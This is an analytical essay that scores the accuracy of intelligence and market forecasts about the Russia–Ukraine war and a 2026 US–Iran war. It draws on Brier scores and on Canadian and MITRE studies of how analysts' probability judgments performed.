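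There was better evidence of Ukrainians' will to fight, and much of it was public. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, about a third of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion with weapons, and about a fifth by other means. People in Kharkiv, a mostly Russian-speaking city near the border, were learning to shoot. US agencies had also seen private polls that suggested strong support for resistance. Vox later reported that the State Department's intelligence bureau, which commissions its own polls abroad, was more confident than other agencies that Ukrainians would fight. The bureau had also dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, but that doesn't make it right in general. Polls can't settle the matter either, because people who say they will fight don't always do so.

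Weeks before the invasion, someone at a private briefing asked intelligence officials whether Zelensky was more like Winston Churchill or Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled Kabul. Espionage could not have answered that question. One official told the Associated Press there was a belief that Zelensky had never faced a crisis on this scale.

The National Intelligence Council then began a review of how the agencies judge a foreign country's will to fight. Haines told the May hearing that the review also covered capacity to fight and was looking at different methods for judging both. The Senate Intelligence Committee separately sent the agencies a classified letter asking how they had assessed Ukraine and Afghanistan. The two cases are hard to learn from together, because an analyst who became more sceptical about American-trained armies after the fall of Kabul would have been more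 wrong about Ukraine.

### The experts outside were wrong too

When Cotton asked why the agencies had erred, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, added that European officials he met in Munich shortly before the invasion had made the same assessments, particularly about control of the skies. Most prominent outside analysts had also expected Russia to win quickly, though not always within days.

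In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a CSIS study, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien reviewed what outside analysts had published before the invasion of Ukraine. They concluded that the analysts had grossly overestimated Russia's army and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively, both with remarkable certainty.

One of the best illustrations of their complaint is an article published in Foreign Policy a month before the invasion. In it, Samuel Charap and Scott Boston, analysts at the RAND Corporation, argued that the military balance was so lopsided that new American weapons would make little difference to Ukraine. Cohen and O'Brien think such pessimism restricted military aid before the war. Once it began, they argue, pessimism made Ukraine's friends slow to send advanced weapons, partly because they thought Russia would overrun the country before Ukraine could use them. King and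 Cotton made the same criticism of the intelligence agencies' forecasts.

The two authors blamed experts for writing much more about Russian equipment, reforms and doctrine than about Ukraine, and for neglecting things that are hard to count, such as morale, corruption and the ability to coordinate different kinds of troops. They also thought the field was small enough for its members to reinforce one another's views. Some of these explanations fit the agencies equally well. Gordon and Berrier gave similar ones, and Haines had acknowledged knowing less about Ukraine.

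The most detailed objections came before the study, because Cohen and O'Brien had been making its argument in articles since 2022. Bettina Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, replied that many specialists had warned against exaggerating Russia's strength. In January 2014 NATO's college had held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?". After Russia seized Crimea later that year, Renz wrote, politicians and pundits who had ignored the Russian army for years began to treat it as formidable. Specialists such as Tor Bukkvoll in Norway and Dmitry Gorenburg in the United States cautioned that the almost unopposed seizure revealed little about how Russia would fare in a hard fight, but few people listened.

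Renz also argued that experts were far from agreeing on a quick Russian victory, and that most of them did not routinely make predictions. She pointed out that analysts have known since at least the 1960s that counting equipment is a poor guide to an army's power. They keep doing it because morale and leadership are hard to measure, and their effects vary from one war to another. She quoted Betts's argument that better procedures won't abolish intelligence failures, and thought it was a mistake to hope that better analysis would produce accurate forecasts.

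The dispute is partly about who counts as an expert. Renz meant people who know Russia and its language and have a record of research on its army, which excludes most television commentators. Cohen and O'Brien focused on the leading voices in the debate. Neither side drew a random sample of forecasts, so it's hard to know how common the error was. Renz's point that specialists seldom made predictions also weakens their defence, since someone who never gave the odds of a Russian victory can't take credit for having doubted it.

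Renz's claim that at least some public analysis was very good is better supported. In November 2021 an American officer, Alex Vershinin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the Russian army had too few trucks to supply a large offensive far from its railways. He was thinking mainly of an attack on NATO countries. Four months later Russian columns north of Kyiv were running short of fuel and food. His article gave readers one good reason to doubt the three-day forecast, but they would also have needed to know that it mattered more than all the articles on new Russian missiles.

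The agreement between agencies, allies and experts was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they all looked at the same Russian reforms, the same wars in Syria and Georgia, and the same counts of tanks and aircraft. Many had read or briefed one another. A dozen forecasts based on largely the same evidence deserve little more weight than one or two.

### How fast did forecasters correct themselves?

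Forecasting sites did no better at first. On Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many volunteers, the combined forecast four days into the war was about a 70% chance that Kyiv would fall by April. A week later it was about 14%, and by mid-March about 2%, according to figures the blogger Scott Alexander published at the time. Scored as in the earlier examples, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as a coin toss, and the second about 0.02.

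The volunteers could correct themselves quickly because so much of the fighting was visible. Ukrainians filmed burnt-out Russian vehicles on their phones, and companies sold satellite pictures of stalled columns. Berrier told the May hearing that the amount of open-source data had been "amazing" and had enriched his agency's assessments. Once the war had begun, outsiders could see much of the evidence that mattered most for judging whether Kyiv would fall.

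It's harder to say how fast the agencies corrected themselves. On the second day of the war, anonymous American officials were still telling reporters that Kyiv could fall within days. By 10 March, Haines and Berrier were admitting mistakes in public. Classified papers may have changed sooner, but the agencies published no probabilities to compare with the volunteers'. One outcome also doesn't prove that 70% was unreasonable. Russian troops captured Hostomel on the second day, and their plan to fly in reinforcements there might have worked if the Ukrainians hadn't already damaged the runway. King complained that the witnesses, as he remembered it, hadn't sounded unsure at all.

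### The long war

In March, Cotton asked whether agencies that had been wrong about the first two weeks of the war might also be wrong about the next two months. In May, Haines and Berrier gave the Senate Armed Services Committee forecasts that can now be checked.

| Forecast, 10 May 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Putin was preparing for a long war, and success in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine might not end it | The war has continued for more than four and a half years since |
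| There was no workable path to negotiation in the short term | The talks of spring 2022 had stalled, and no settlement followed |
| Russia could not extend its hold along the coast as far as Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria without some form of mobilisation | It never did so, even after mobilising |
| Putin was increasingly likely to turn to drastic measures such as martial law | He called up reservists in September and declared martial law in occupied areas in October |
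| Unless Russia mobilised, neither side would break through | Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in early September, before Russia mobilised |
| Russia's economy would shrink by about 10% in 2022 | It shrank by about 1–2%, by official Russian figures |

US intelligence officials were right on the main point, that the war would be long, and they reached that conclusion while many people still hoped for a quick settlement. But any newspaper reader could see by then that both sides had armies in the field and thought they could gain by fighting. Secret information might have been more of an advantage in forecasting the breakthrough, which the officials missed. Berrier did tell another senator that he expected a stalemate only if neither side changed what it was doing, and the US began supplying medium-range rocket launchers that summer. That condition makes his forecast more defensible, but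 less useful to anyone who expected American aid to grow.

Outsiders made the same error about Russia's economy. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that it would shrink by 8.5% that year, and the World Bank forecast a fall of about 11%. Most forecasters were probably again relying on similar evidence, and they underrated how well the Russian government and central bank would adapt.

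The agencies also had to predict Russia's reaction to Western help. In March 2022 they judged that sending Ukraine MiG-29 fighters might provoke a serious Russian response, which counted against a Polish offer to supply them. Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s a year later, F-16s followed in 2024, and Russia did not attack NATO. This doesn't prove the analysts wrong, because they had said only that Russia might react, and they said it in the tense first weeks of the war. Haines also judged that Putin was unlikely to use nuclear weapons unless he saw a threat to the existence of his state or regime, and that judgment has held up so far.

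The agencies' best-known success in forecasting the course of the war became public through a leak. In early 2023 Ukraine was preparing a large offensive to cut the land route between Russia and Crimea. In April reporters found classified papers that Jack Teixeira, an American airman, had posted in an online chat group. In one, dated February, analysts predicted that shortages of trained troops and ammunition would limit Ukraine to "modest territorial gains". American officials publicly expressed confidence in Ukraine's preparations, and Ben Hodges, a retired general who had commanded the US Army in Europe, had said that Ukraine could retake Crimea by the end of August. The offensive began in June, advanced less than 20 kilometres in its main sector and had stalled by November.

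This time secret information probably did help. By 2023 the US and its allies were training and equipping Ukraine's new brigades, so American analysts could see which ones were short of tanks or shells. This closed the gap in their knowledge of Ukraine that Haines had described the year before. Independent analysts could see the Russian trenches in commercial satellite pictures, and some warned that breaking through them would be hard, but they knew much less about Ukraine's stocks.

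Another leaked paper was less accurate as a forecast. Analysts projected that at current rates of use Ukraine would exhaust the missiles for its main Soviet-built air defence systems by early May. Ukraine rationed the missiles, its allies sent more of them along with other systems, and its air defences did not collapse. The projection was probably sensible as a warning to the allies, who could act on it, but a member of the public who read it as a prediction would have been much too pessimistic.

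### What does Russia want, and will it stop?

In their annual public threat survey in March 2025, the agencies judged that Russia had gained the upper hand over the previous year and that a war of attrition suited its strengths, though Putin would not achieve the total victory he had wanted in 2022. By December 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was describing "virtually a strategic stalemate" in which Russia was not doing well, as Reuters reported in *Russia unlikely to weigh deal to end Ukraine war until spring* (2026). Either the survey was too favourable to Russia or the balance has shifted since, and it's hard to tell which from outside.

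Judgments of Russia's aims have been more contentious. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the intelligence, that the agencies still believed Putin wanted to capture all of Ukraine and reclaim parts of Europe that had belonged to the Soviet empire. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, denied this and said the assessment was that Russia lacked the capability to conquer and occupy Ukraine. Her reply left the question of his aims open, because a leader can want something he is unable to take. A similar confusion between will and capacity had divided King and Berrier. Predicting when Russia might settle requires knowing both what Putin wants and what he thinks he can get, and the latter can change after a bad month at the front.

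On 5 December 2026 Ratcliffe made a forecast that nobody can yet test. He told a defence conference in California that Putin was unlikely to consider a diplomatic end to the war until at least the spring, and that Ukraine would be able to hold its position in the coming months. If Ukraine did not fall this winter, he thought, Putin might have to consider options he was now rejecting. Ratcliffe also said that Putin had been getting "rosier assessments" of the war than American intelligence supported, and that he had travelled to Russia to give Putin a clearer picture. He added, "We have the best intelligence in the world" (Hürriyet Daily News, *CIA Chief*).

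One reason to give the forecast extra credit is that Ratcliffe was contradicting the president's public line, which an official seldom does for convenience. President Trump and his negotiators have repeatedly said that Moscow wants a deal. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had reportedly told NATO ministers that week that Russia was not serious about a settlement.

But one can expect the war to last through the winter without any secret information. By one crude rule, something with no known end date that has lasted for a time *T* has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting a further time *t*. The war had lasted about 57 months when Ratcliffe spoke, and spring was about three and a half months away, so the rule gives a chance of 57/60.5, or about 94%, that the war will still be going on when spring arrives. Ratcliffe's prediction was slightly different, since Putin could consider diplomacy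 without ending the war, but a winter without peace would be weak evidence that the CIA knows more than anyone else.

Ratcliffe's forecast that Ukraine will hold its position is a better test, because fronts that have barely moved for months can give way in days, as the Russian front did near Kharkiv in 2022. But the result will depend on how one defines holding a position, since he didn't say how much ground Ukraine could lose before he would count himself wrong.

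## What did the classified assessment add in the 2026 war with Iran?

Ratcliffe's forecast for Ukraine will take months to test. American forecasts about Iran can be tested soon, because traders have been betting on whether its government will fall by 31 December 2026. The government was still in power in early December.

About a week before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the National Intelligence Council finished a classified report on what a war would do to Iran's government. Its analysts expected the government to survive either a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders or a broad assault on both the leaders and government institutions. If the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, died, they thought the clergy and the armed forces would follow procedures designed to keep power in the same hands. They called it "unlikely" that Iran's fragmented opposition would take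 control, according to *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They apparently did not consider an American ground invasion or a plan to arm Iran's Kurds.

Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, gave a similar account for the Associated Press. Their two sources said the analysts saw no powerful or unified opposition coalition ready to take over. One or both may also have been among the Post's three sources, so the two stories may not be independent.

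An Israeli strike killed Khamenei on the first day of the war. On 8 March Iran's senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects clerical rule, had been pushing for Mojtaba.

### When the warnings became public

The public knows the pre-war warnings only from leaks, and a forecast leaked after the event deserves less credit because nobody can check what else the forecasters had said.

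| Warning given before the war | When it became public | What readers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| CIA: hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei | 28 February | The attack had begun |
| National Intelligence Council: neither kind of campaign was likely to bring in a new government | About 7 March | Khamenei was dead, but Iran had not announced a successor |
| Intelligence agencies: Iran might try to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil | By mid-March | Shipping through the strait had slowed to a trickle |
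| Director of National Intelligence: a more extreme government might take over and be readier to seek nuclear weapons | Late August | Mojtaba Khamenei had been supreme leader for more than five months |

The CIA's forecast has the best date but the least certain wording. In the Reuters story *Prior to Iran attacks, CIA assessed Khamenei would be replaced*, Banco (2026) wrote that Guard hardliners "would likely" replace Khamenei. Another version of the story used "could", and a third source called this one of several scenarios. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing Reuters, added "equally hard-line clerics" to the possible successors. Mojtaba Khamenei, a cleric with the Guard's support, fits this longer list better, but the longer list was also easier to get right. "Could" doesn't correspond to any probability on the official scale.

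On 16 March Trump said of Iran's attacks on Gulf states that "nobody expected that". A person familiar with the intelligence told the Post that Trump had been warned before the war that the Guard would probably become more entrenched (Nakashima, Strobel and George, *US intelligence says Iran’s regime is consolidating power*). The warning about the Strait of Hormuz was probably accurate too, but it required little inside knowledge. American military planners had prepared for a closure of the strait for decades, according to *Missing Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

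### The optimistic forecast was secret too

On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave Trump a much more hopeful forecast in the White House Situation Room, according to the Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account based on anonymous interviews. The Israelis said that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks. They thought Iran would be too weak to block the strait and was very unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries. Mossad's intelligence indicated that street protests would resume, and the Israelis argued that heavy bombing could help the opposition overthrow the government.

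Both sides had seen secret intelligence, so Trump couldn't use that to choose between them. Israel's agencies knew Iran very well, but Israel also wanted American help, as it had in May 1967, when the Mossad sent Washington a forecast that was far too gloomy. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump that overselling was "standard operating procedure for the Israelis".

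US analysts assessed Netanyahu's case overnight and judged that the US could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's capacity to threaten its neighbours. They thought the idea of a popular uprising and a new secular government was "detached from reality", and Ratcliffe called the Israelis' scenarios for regime change "farcical". He said regime change could still happen, because wars are unpredictable, but that Trump should not treat it as an achievable objective. Someone who heard only "farcical" would have put the chance near zero, well below the range that "unlikely" covers on the official scale.

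The American analysts were right about the uprising, at least so far, but too hopeful about curbing Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. In May a US official said that Iran still had about 70% of its pre-war missiles and 75% of its mobile launchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). In July Iranian attacks on US bases killed three Americans in Jordan. However, the analysts had said only that curbing the threat was achievable, and a longer campaign might have done more than the first round of bombing, which lasted less than six weeks. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the agencies did their job and the president discounted their warnings. That is largely fair, but it leaves out the analysts' optimistic judgment about the threat, which made the war sound more promising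 than it was.

Secret sources helped most with counting what had survived the bombing. Trump said in May that Iran had perhaps 18 or 19% of its missiles left, but outsiders had no good way to check that number because it depended on what was inside tunnels. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Iran could use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. But analysts inside and outside the government told the Post that cheap drones, which Iran can build in small warehouses, mattered more than missiles for controlling the strait.

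### What did the market say?

On the first day of the war, Polymarket traders gave Iran's regime a 51% chance of falling by the end of the year. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Markets Bet Against His Iran War* presented this as a lack of faith in the president, but traders apparently thought the regime was more likely to fall than his own intelligence analysts did.

The article also cited Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, where traders put the chance that Khamenei would be gone by 1 July at 68%. Those odds were for Khamenei's departure, not the fall of the government. He was dead within a day, and the government carried on. Ratcliffe had drawn the same distinction two days before the attack, when he told Trump that regime change was possible if it just meant killing the supreme leader.

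"Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so the gap between the market and the analysts was between 6 and 31 percentage points. Some of it may come from differences between the questions. Polymarket's traders were betting on the regime falling for any reason, including an American invasion. The leaked "unlikely" referred to the opposition taking control, which is only one way for a regime to fall, and the analysts seem to have considered only air campaigns.

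Suppose the traders thought an invasion was 25% likely and gave the regime an 80% chance of falling if it happened. Invasion would then account for 20 of the 51 percentage points, leaving 31, and the regime's chance of falling without an invasion would be about 41% (0.31 ÷ 0.75). An analyst following the official scale would call that "unlikely". These numbers are invented, and the traders may have thought an invasion far less likely, but the example shows that the two forecasts could have been consistent.

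The time periods may also differ. The market question ends on 31 December, but the leaks did not show how far ahead the analysts were looking. If they were looking several years ahead, their forecast was more pessimistic about regime change than the same word would be in a ten-month forecast.

### How fast did the traders change their minds?

The price of a contract like this should fall a little each day the regime survives, because less of the year is left. The last column of the table shows what the price would have been if traders' estimate of the daily risk had stayed the same as on 28 February.

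| Date in 2026 | Price of the regime falling by 31 December | Price if the daily risk had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 51% | 51% |
| About 12 March | 32.5% | 50% |
| Late April | 23% | 44% |

The later prices come from PolyPulse's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?* and Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*, pages on two sites that track Polymarket. Nearly all of the early drop came from traders changing their minds. By mid-August they put the chance of the regime falling by 30 September at 2%, according to Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?*

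The price of about 12 March is the exact midpoint of the "unlikely" range. On that reading, traders reached the analysts' view about three weeks after the analysts finished their report. But they may not have reached it independently, because the Post had published the report's main findings a few days earlier. Iran chose its new leader the day after the Post's story, so the price alone can't separate what traders learned from the leak from what they learned from the news.

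A cautious outsider could have done better than the market from the start. In the war's first week, when Khamenei was already dead and the price was still 51%, *Iran on Markets, Markets on Iran*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, argued that most such odds looked too high. The author was tempted to bet that all the leaders would stay in office, and wondered whether the prices were ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from 51% gives 41%, which is also within the analysts' range.

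If Iran's government survives until 31 December, the market's first-day price will have a Brier score of 0.26. The analysts' score will be between 0.04 and 0.20, or about 0.11 at the midpoint of their probability range. The analysts' clearly better score would still be weak evidence that they are better forecasters. The market gave the government a 49% chance of surviving, and the analysts' "unlikely" implies a 55% to 80% chance of survival, so survival is only 1.1 to 1.6 times as probable on their numbers as on the market's. Someone who began with no view about whose numbers were better should end up between 53% and 62% confident that the analysts' were.

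The market price may also have reflected some inside information. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a spike in bets on the war shortly before the first strikes. But as with the bets on Maduro's capture, such information would have helped traders predict the timing of an attack much more than its aftermath.

### Did the forecast need secrets?

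Much of the analysts' reasoning was available to anyone who had studied Iran. The constitution sets out how a clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, replaces a supreme leader. The opposition's divisions were well known, and in January the security forces had killed thousands of protesters without splitting. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the Post that the Council's conclusion sounded like "a deeply informed assessment" of institutions that had existed for many years. She was praising the analysts' knowledge of Iran, which she and other scholars share.

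Published research on bombing supported the same conclusion. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing succeeds when it defeats an enemy's military strategy, and seldom when it targets leaders, the economy or civilians. He also doubted that it provokes coups or revolts. Two apparent exceptions are little evidence against his view. Slobodan Milošević lost power in Serbia after an election and mass protests in October 2000, more than a year after NATO stopped bombing. Gaddafi fell in 2011 during a NATO air campaign, but Libyan rebels were fighting his army on the ground.

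Iran had no comparable rebel army. Jonathan Panikoff, a former deputy national intelligence officer now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the Post in March that "somebody with guns fundamentally has to switch sides or stand aside." Spies might have been able to find out whether any commander was considering either. If the intelligence analysts had looked for defectors and found none, they had better grounds for their forecast than a scholar who had simply heard of none. The leaks don't show whether they did.

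Iran's recent troubles were a reason to think history was a poor guide this time. The country had just come through the war of June 2025 and a winter of protests, and Netanyahu and senior US officials told Trump that it was weaker than it had been in decades, according to Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. A careful reader of Pape might have put the chance of collapse at 10% on history alone, then raised it to 20% or 30% because of these troubles, which is roughly what the analysts estimated.

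Late in February the CIA learned that Khamenei would meet other leaders above ground in daylight. No scholar could have worked that out, and it determined when the attack began. The information was useful for a few days but gave no indication of who would rule Iran afterwards. RUSI's commentary similarly calls intelligence the bedrock of the war's short-term success but finds little sign that it influenced the president's policy.

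The Council's forecast was somewhat more credible than an equally gloomy one from a critic of the president, for a reason unrelated to secret information. The Council had an incentive to tell him what he wanted to hear, since Gabbard had fired its acting head the year before over a memo that contradicted the administration, but its analysts gave him an unwelcome forecast anyway.

### The July assessment and after

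The US and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 7 April and later a memorandum of understanding, but it broke down, and American bombing resumed in late June. By 21 July the US had struck Iran on ten nights in a row. In a new assessment, written mainly by the CIA, analysts judged that Iran was unlikely to soften its negotiating position. According to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN HOLDS FIRM* (2026), a summary of the Post's report, they thought Iran's leaders put the regime's survival above everything else and could absorb further attacks, even after losing senior officials and much of their military hardware.

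Political Wire's *Intel Says U.S. Strikes Unlikely to Move Iran* (2026) quotes the Post's wording, which limits the forecast to strikes "like those now underway". DeCamp's headline, *US Intelligence Assessment Says the US Cannot Bomb Iran Into Capitulation* (2026), leaves out both that limit and the uncertainty, though the article keeps "unlikely". DeCamp works for Antiwar.com, which opposes the war.

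Officials saw three ways forward: a return to negotiations, repeated cycles of attacks and calm, or a US ground operation, which they thought unlikely. The first two soon happened, but a list that included both talks and fighting was unlikely to be wrong. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts since February had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. By early September both sides were attacking again. On 24 September negotiators in New York were discussing a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the US would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

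The narrower judgment about strikes was more informative, but it is hard to tell whether it was right. Iran's leaders were still insisting on control of the strait in July, so their later willingness to discuss reopening it could look like the softening that analysts had thought unlikely. But by late August Trump was relying mainly on economic pressure, and the proposed deal would have required an American concession too.

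News reports also worded forecasts of that economic pressure differently. In May the Post reported the CIA's view that Iran could survive the blockade for "at least three to four months" before more severe hardship. Egypt Independent's summary of a CNN report gave a similar assessment as "up to four months", a maximum rather than a minimum, which could lead readers to expect Iran to give in sooner. Iran was still bargaining over the blockade in late September, more than four months after the assessment, which fits the Post's wording better. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli researcher who once ran the Iran branch of military intelligence, told the Post in May that even several months of blockade would not make Iran give in.

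In early September US analysts judged that Iran's leaders were more confident than before and increasingly believed they could keep fighting for months, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report. Officials who had seen the assessments found it hard to imagine a comprehensive agreement. Three months later Ratcliffe praised Trump's "strategic patience" with Iran, which suggests there was still no settlement. He also said that US intelligence knew exactly what Iran was doing with its nuclear programme, according to PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026).

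He may be right about the programme, since spies can find out that kind of thing. Gabbard's warning was about whether a more radical leadership would decide to seek a bomb, which is harder to find out. In August Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner who had become secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, publicly suggested that Iran might need to reconsider its long-standing rejection of nuclear weapons.

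## How accurate are intelligence forecasts when they are scored?

The National Intelligence Council's forecast about Iran was a single judgment, which is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. The older cases are a skewed sample because people remember them for their dramatic results. A fairer test is to check every forecast in a large set of reports, including the hundreds that people have forgotten. Intelligence agencies seldom do this, and the most thorough public test comes from Canada.

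### The Canadian scorecard

Between March 2005 and December 2011, fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts. For example, an analyst who thought two countries were "very unlikely" to start a war in the next six months recorded a probability of 1 in 10. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so officials who received the finished versions saw only the words. Alan Barnes was already checking the forecasts against events when he met David Mandel, a government defence researcher, who offered to do the statistics, Mandel recalled in the magazine Policy Options.

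Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). In 94% of them, analysts had given what actually happened a better than even chance. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate. The forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in psychologist Philip Tetlock's well-known study of political predictions.

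Senior analysts forecast better than junior analysts. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes calculated that changing every 75% forecast to 90%, and every 60% forecast to 75%, would have cut the typical gap between the analysts' probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5. The analysts were most hesitant on difficult subjects and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this was because analysts had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials. They warn against making another agency's forecasts bolder without first studying that agency's record.

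The score leaves out many of the judgments in the reports:

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| Those with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those in the final sample | 1,514 |

Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities because their wording was too vague to judge whether they had come true. When they put these back in, with partial credit for partial outcomes, the average score worsened only to 0.090. Counting forecasts with words such as "could" and "might" as 50% gave a score of 0.097, and both scores are still good.

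Conditional forecasts made up 15% of the judgments, and Mandel and Barnes did not score any of them. This omission matters for wars because analysts often forecast that something will happen "if" or "unless" something else does. The 2007 estimate on Iraq included an "unless" about efforts to reverse the violence, so the Canadian study would not have scored it in that form.

### How easy questions flatter a score

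A good Brier score may reflect easy questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare guessing coin flips with guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. The best forecast for a coin flip is 50%, which scores 0.25. The best forecast for an ace is 1 in 13, which scores about 0.07 on average (1/13 × 12/13). The card guesser scores about as well as the Canadian analysts but has no more skill than the coin guesser.

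Abbot Smith, who had been Sherman Kent's deputy at the CIA's estimates office, raised the same problem in 1969 in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He guessed that the great majority of judgments in estimates were right, but thought most were "simply too easy". He compared a batting average based on them to that of a major-league team playing amateurs on a vacant lot.

Unlike the deck of cards, the Canadian questions were about events that happened fairly often, so always giving the average frequency would have scored 0.240. This doesn't prove that the questions were hard, because analysts can word an easy judgment as a forecast that something will happen or that it won't. Suppose a report contains ten forecasts that a ruler will stay in power and ten that a ruler will fall, and all twenty rulers stay. Half the forecast events happened, so giving 50% each time scores 0.25,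 but someone who expects nothing to change gets a nearly perfect score. The Canadian sample did mix both kinds of forecast.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy topics explained the analysts' success. They used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were worded precisely enough to convert into numbers. Analysts did as well on their reports' key judgments, which presumably weren't trivial, as on the rest. Near-certain forecasts separated events from non-events less well than more cautious ones did, so they weren't the main source of the good results. The analysts would have done far better than various kinds of guesswork even if all 1,609 vague forecasts were counted as 50%.

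This is fairly good evidence that the analysts had real skill, but guesswork is easy to beat. For a member of the public, it is more useful to compare the analysts with a well-informed person who answers the same questions without the intelligence reports. An American study came closer to making that comparison.

### Scoring American reports

Paul Lehner, a researcher at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, worked with several colleagues on a method for scoring reports written in words. People read a report and state the probability it seems to imply for an event, and the researchers score those probabilities against what happened. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) applied the method to ten unclassified products, including the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The forecasts were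 reasonably well calibrated, and events that analysts had described in stronger language happened more often. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to fourteen documents.

Asking readers for a number makes more sense than looking for one probability word, because a report's message can depend on the whole text. Smith describes the September 1962 estimate on Cuba, which contained no statement that the Soviet Union would "probably" not put missiles there. Analysts discussed the possibility at length without reaching a conclusion, but readers still came away thinking that the analysts didn't expect the missiles, which the Soviet Union did send.

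In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Lehner used the same approach on classified reports. They drew 99 forecast questions from 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, which officials regarded as high-quality work by leading experts from several agencies. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports first gave their own probability for an event, then read the report and gave the probability they thought it implied. The researchers also posted the questions on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, the play-money market for people with clearances.

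| Source of the probability | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, as readers understood them | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Reports, adjusted by readers for later news | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own guesses before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |

The average error is the distance between the probability and what happened, without squaring. The Brier scores come from Mandel's 2019 commentary, *Too soon to tell*. Judged by the Brier score, the reports as these readers understood them did about as well as answering 50% to everything, though that strategy would have had a worse average error, of 0.5.

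The readers' own guesses look clearly worse than the market on average error but almost equal to it on the Brier score. One possible reason is that average error favors bold forecasts. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% will have an average error of 0.42, while one who says 0% will have an average error of 0.30. The forecaster who says 30% gets the better Brier score.

The market had newer information than the reports, because each report's questions were posted 13 to 237 days after it was published. Stastny and Lehner found that the market's lead in accuracy was smaller for the older reports, although newer information would be expected to make it larger. The market also stayed ahead when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later news.

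Both the reports and the market overestimated how likely events were. Of 29 events that readers thought the reports gave a 20% to 40% chance, one happened. Of 24 given a 60% to 80% chance, eight happened. The market's figures for the same ranges were 4 of 35 and 4 of 15. If this pattern holds generally, someone who hears that a collapse or a breakthrough is "likely" should assume it is a little less likely than that suggests. But the sample is small, and Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually hard.

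### Were the readers to blame?

Mandel argued that the study had mostly measured the judgment of its five readers. Each had written down a personal forecast just before estimating what the report implied, and the first number was likely to influence the second. The readers' own forecasts and their interpretations of the reports had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The readers also varied widely in skill, with average Brier scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy might have depended on who read them.

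He also doubted that the market had done better because it combined many people's views, since five analysts working alone had matched it. Participants in the market chose which questions to answer and when to update, whereas report writers usually had assigned topics and deadlines.

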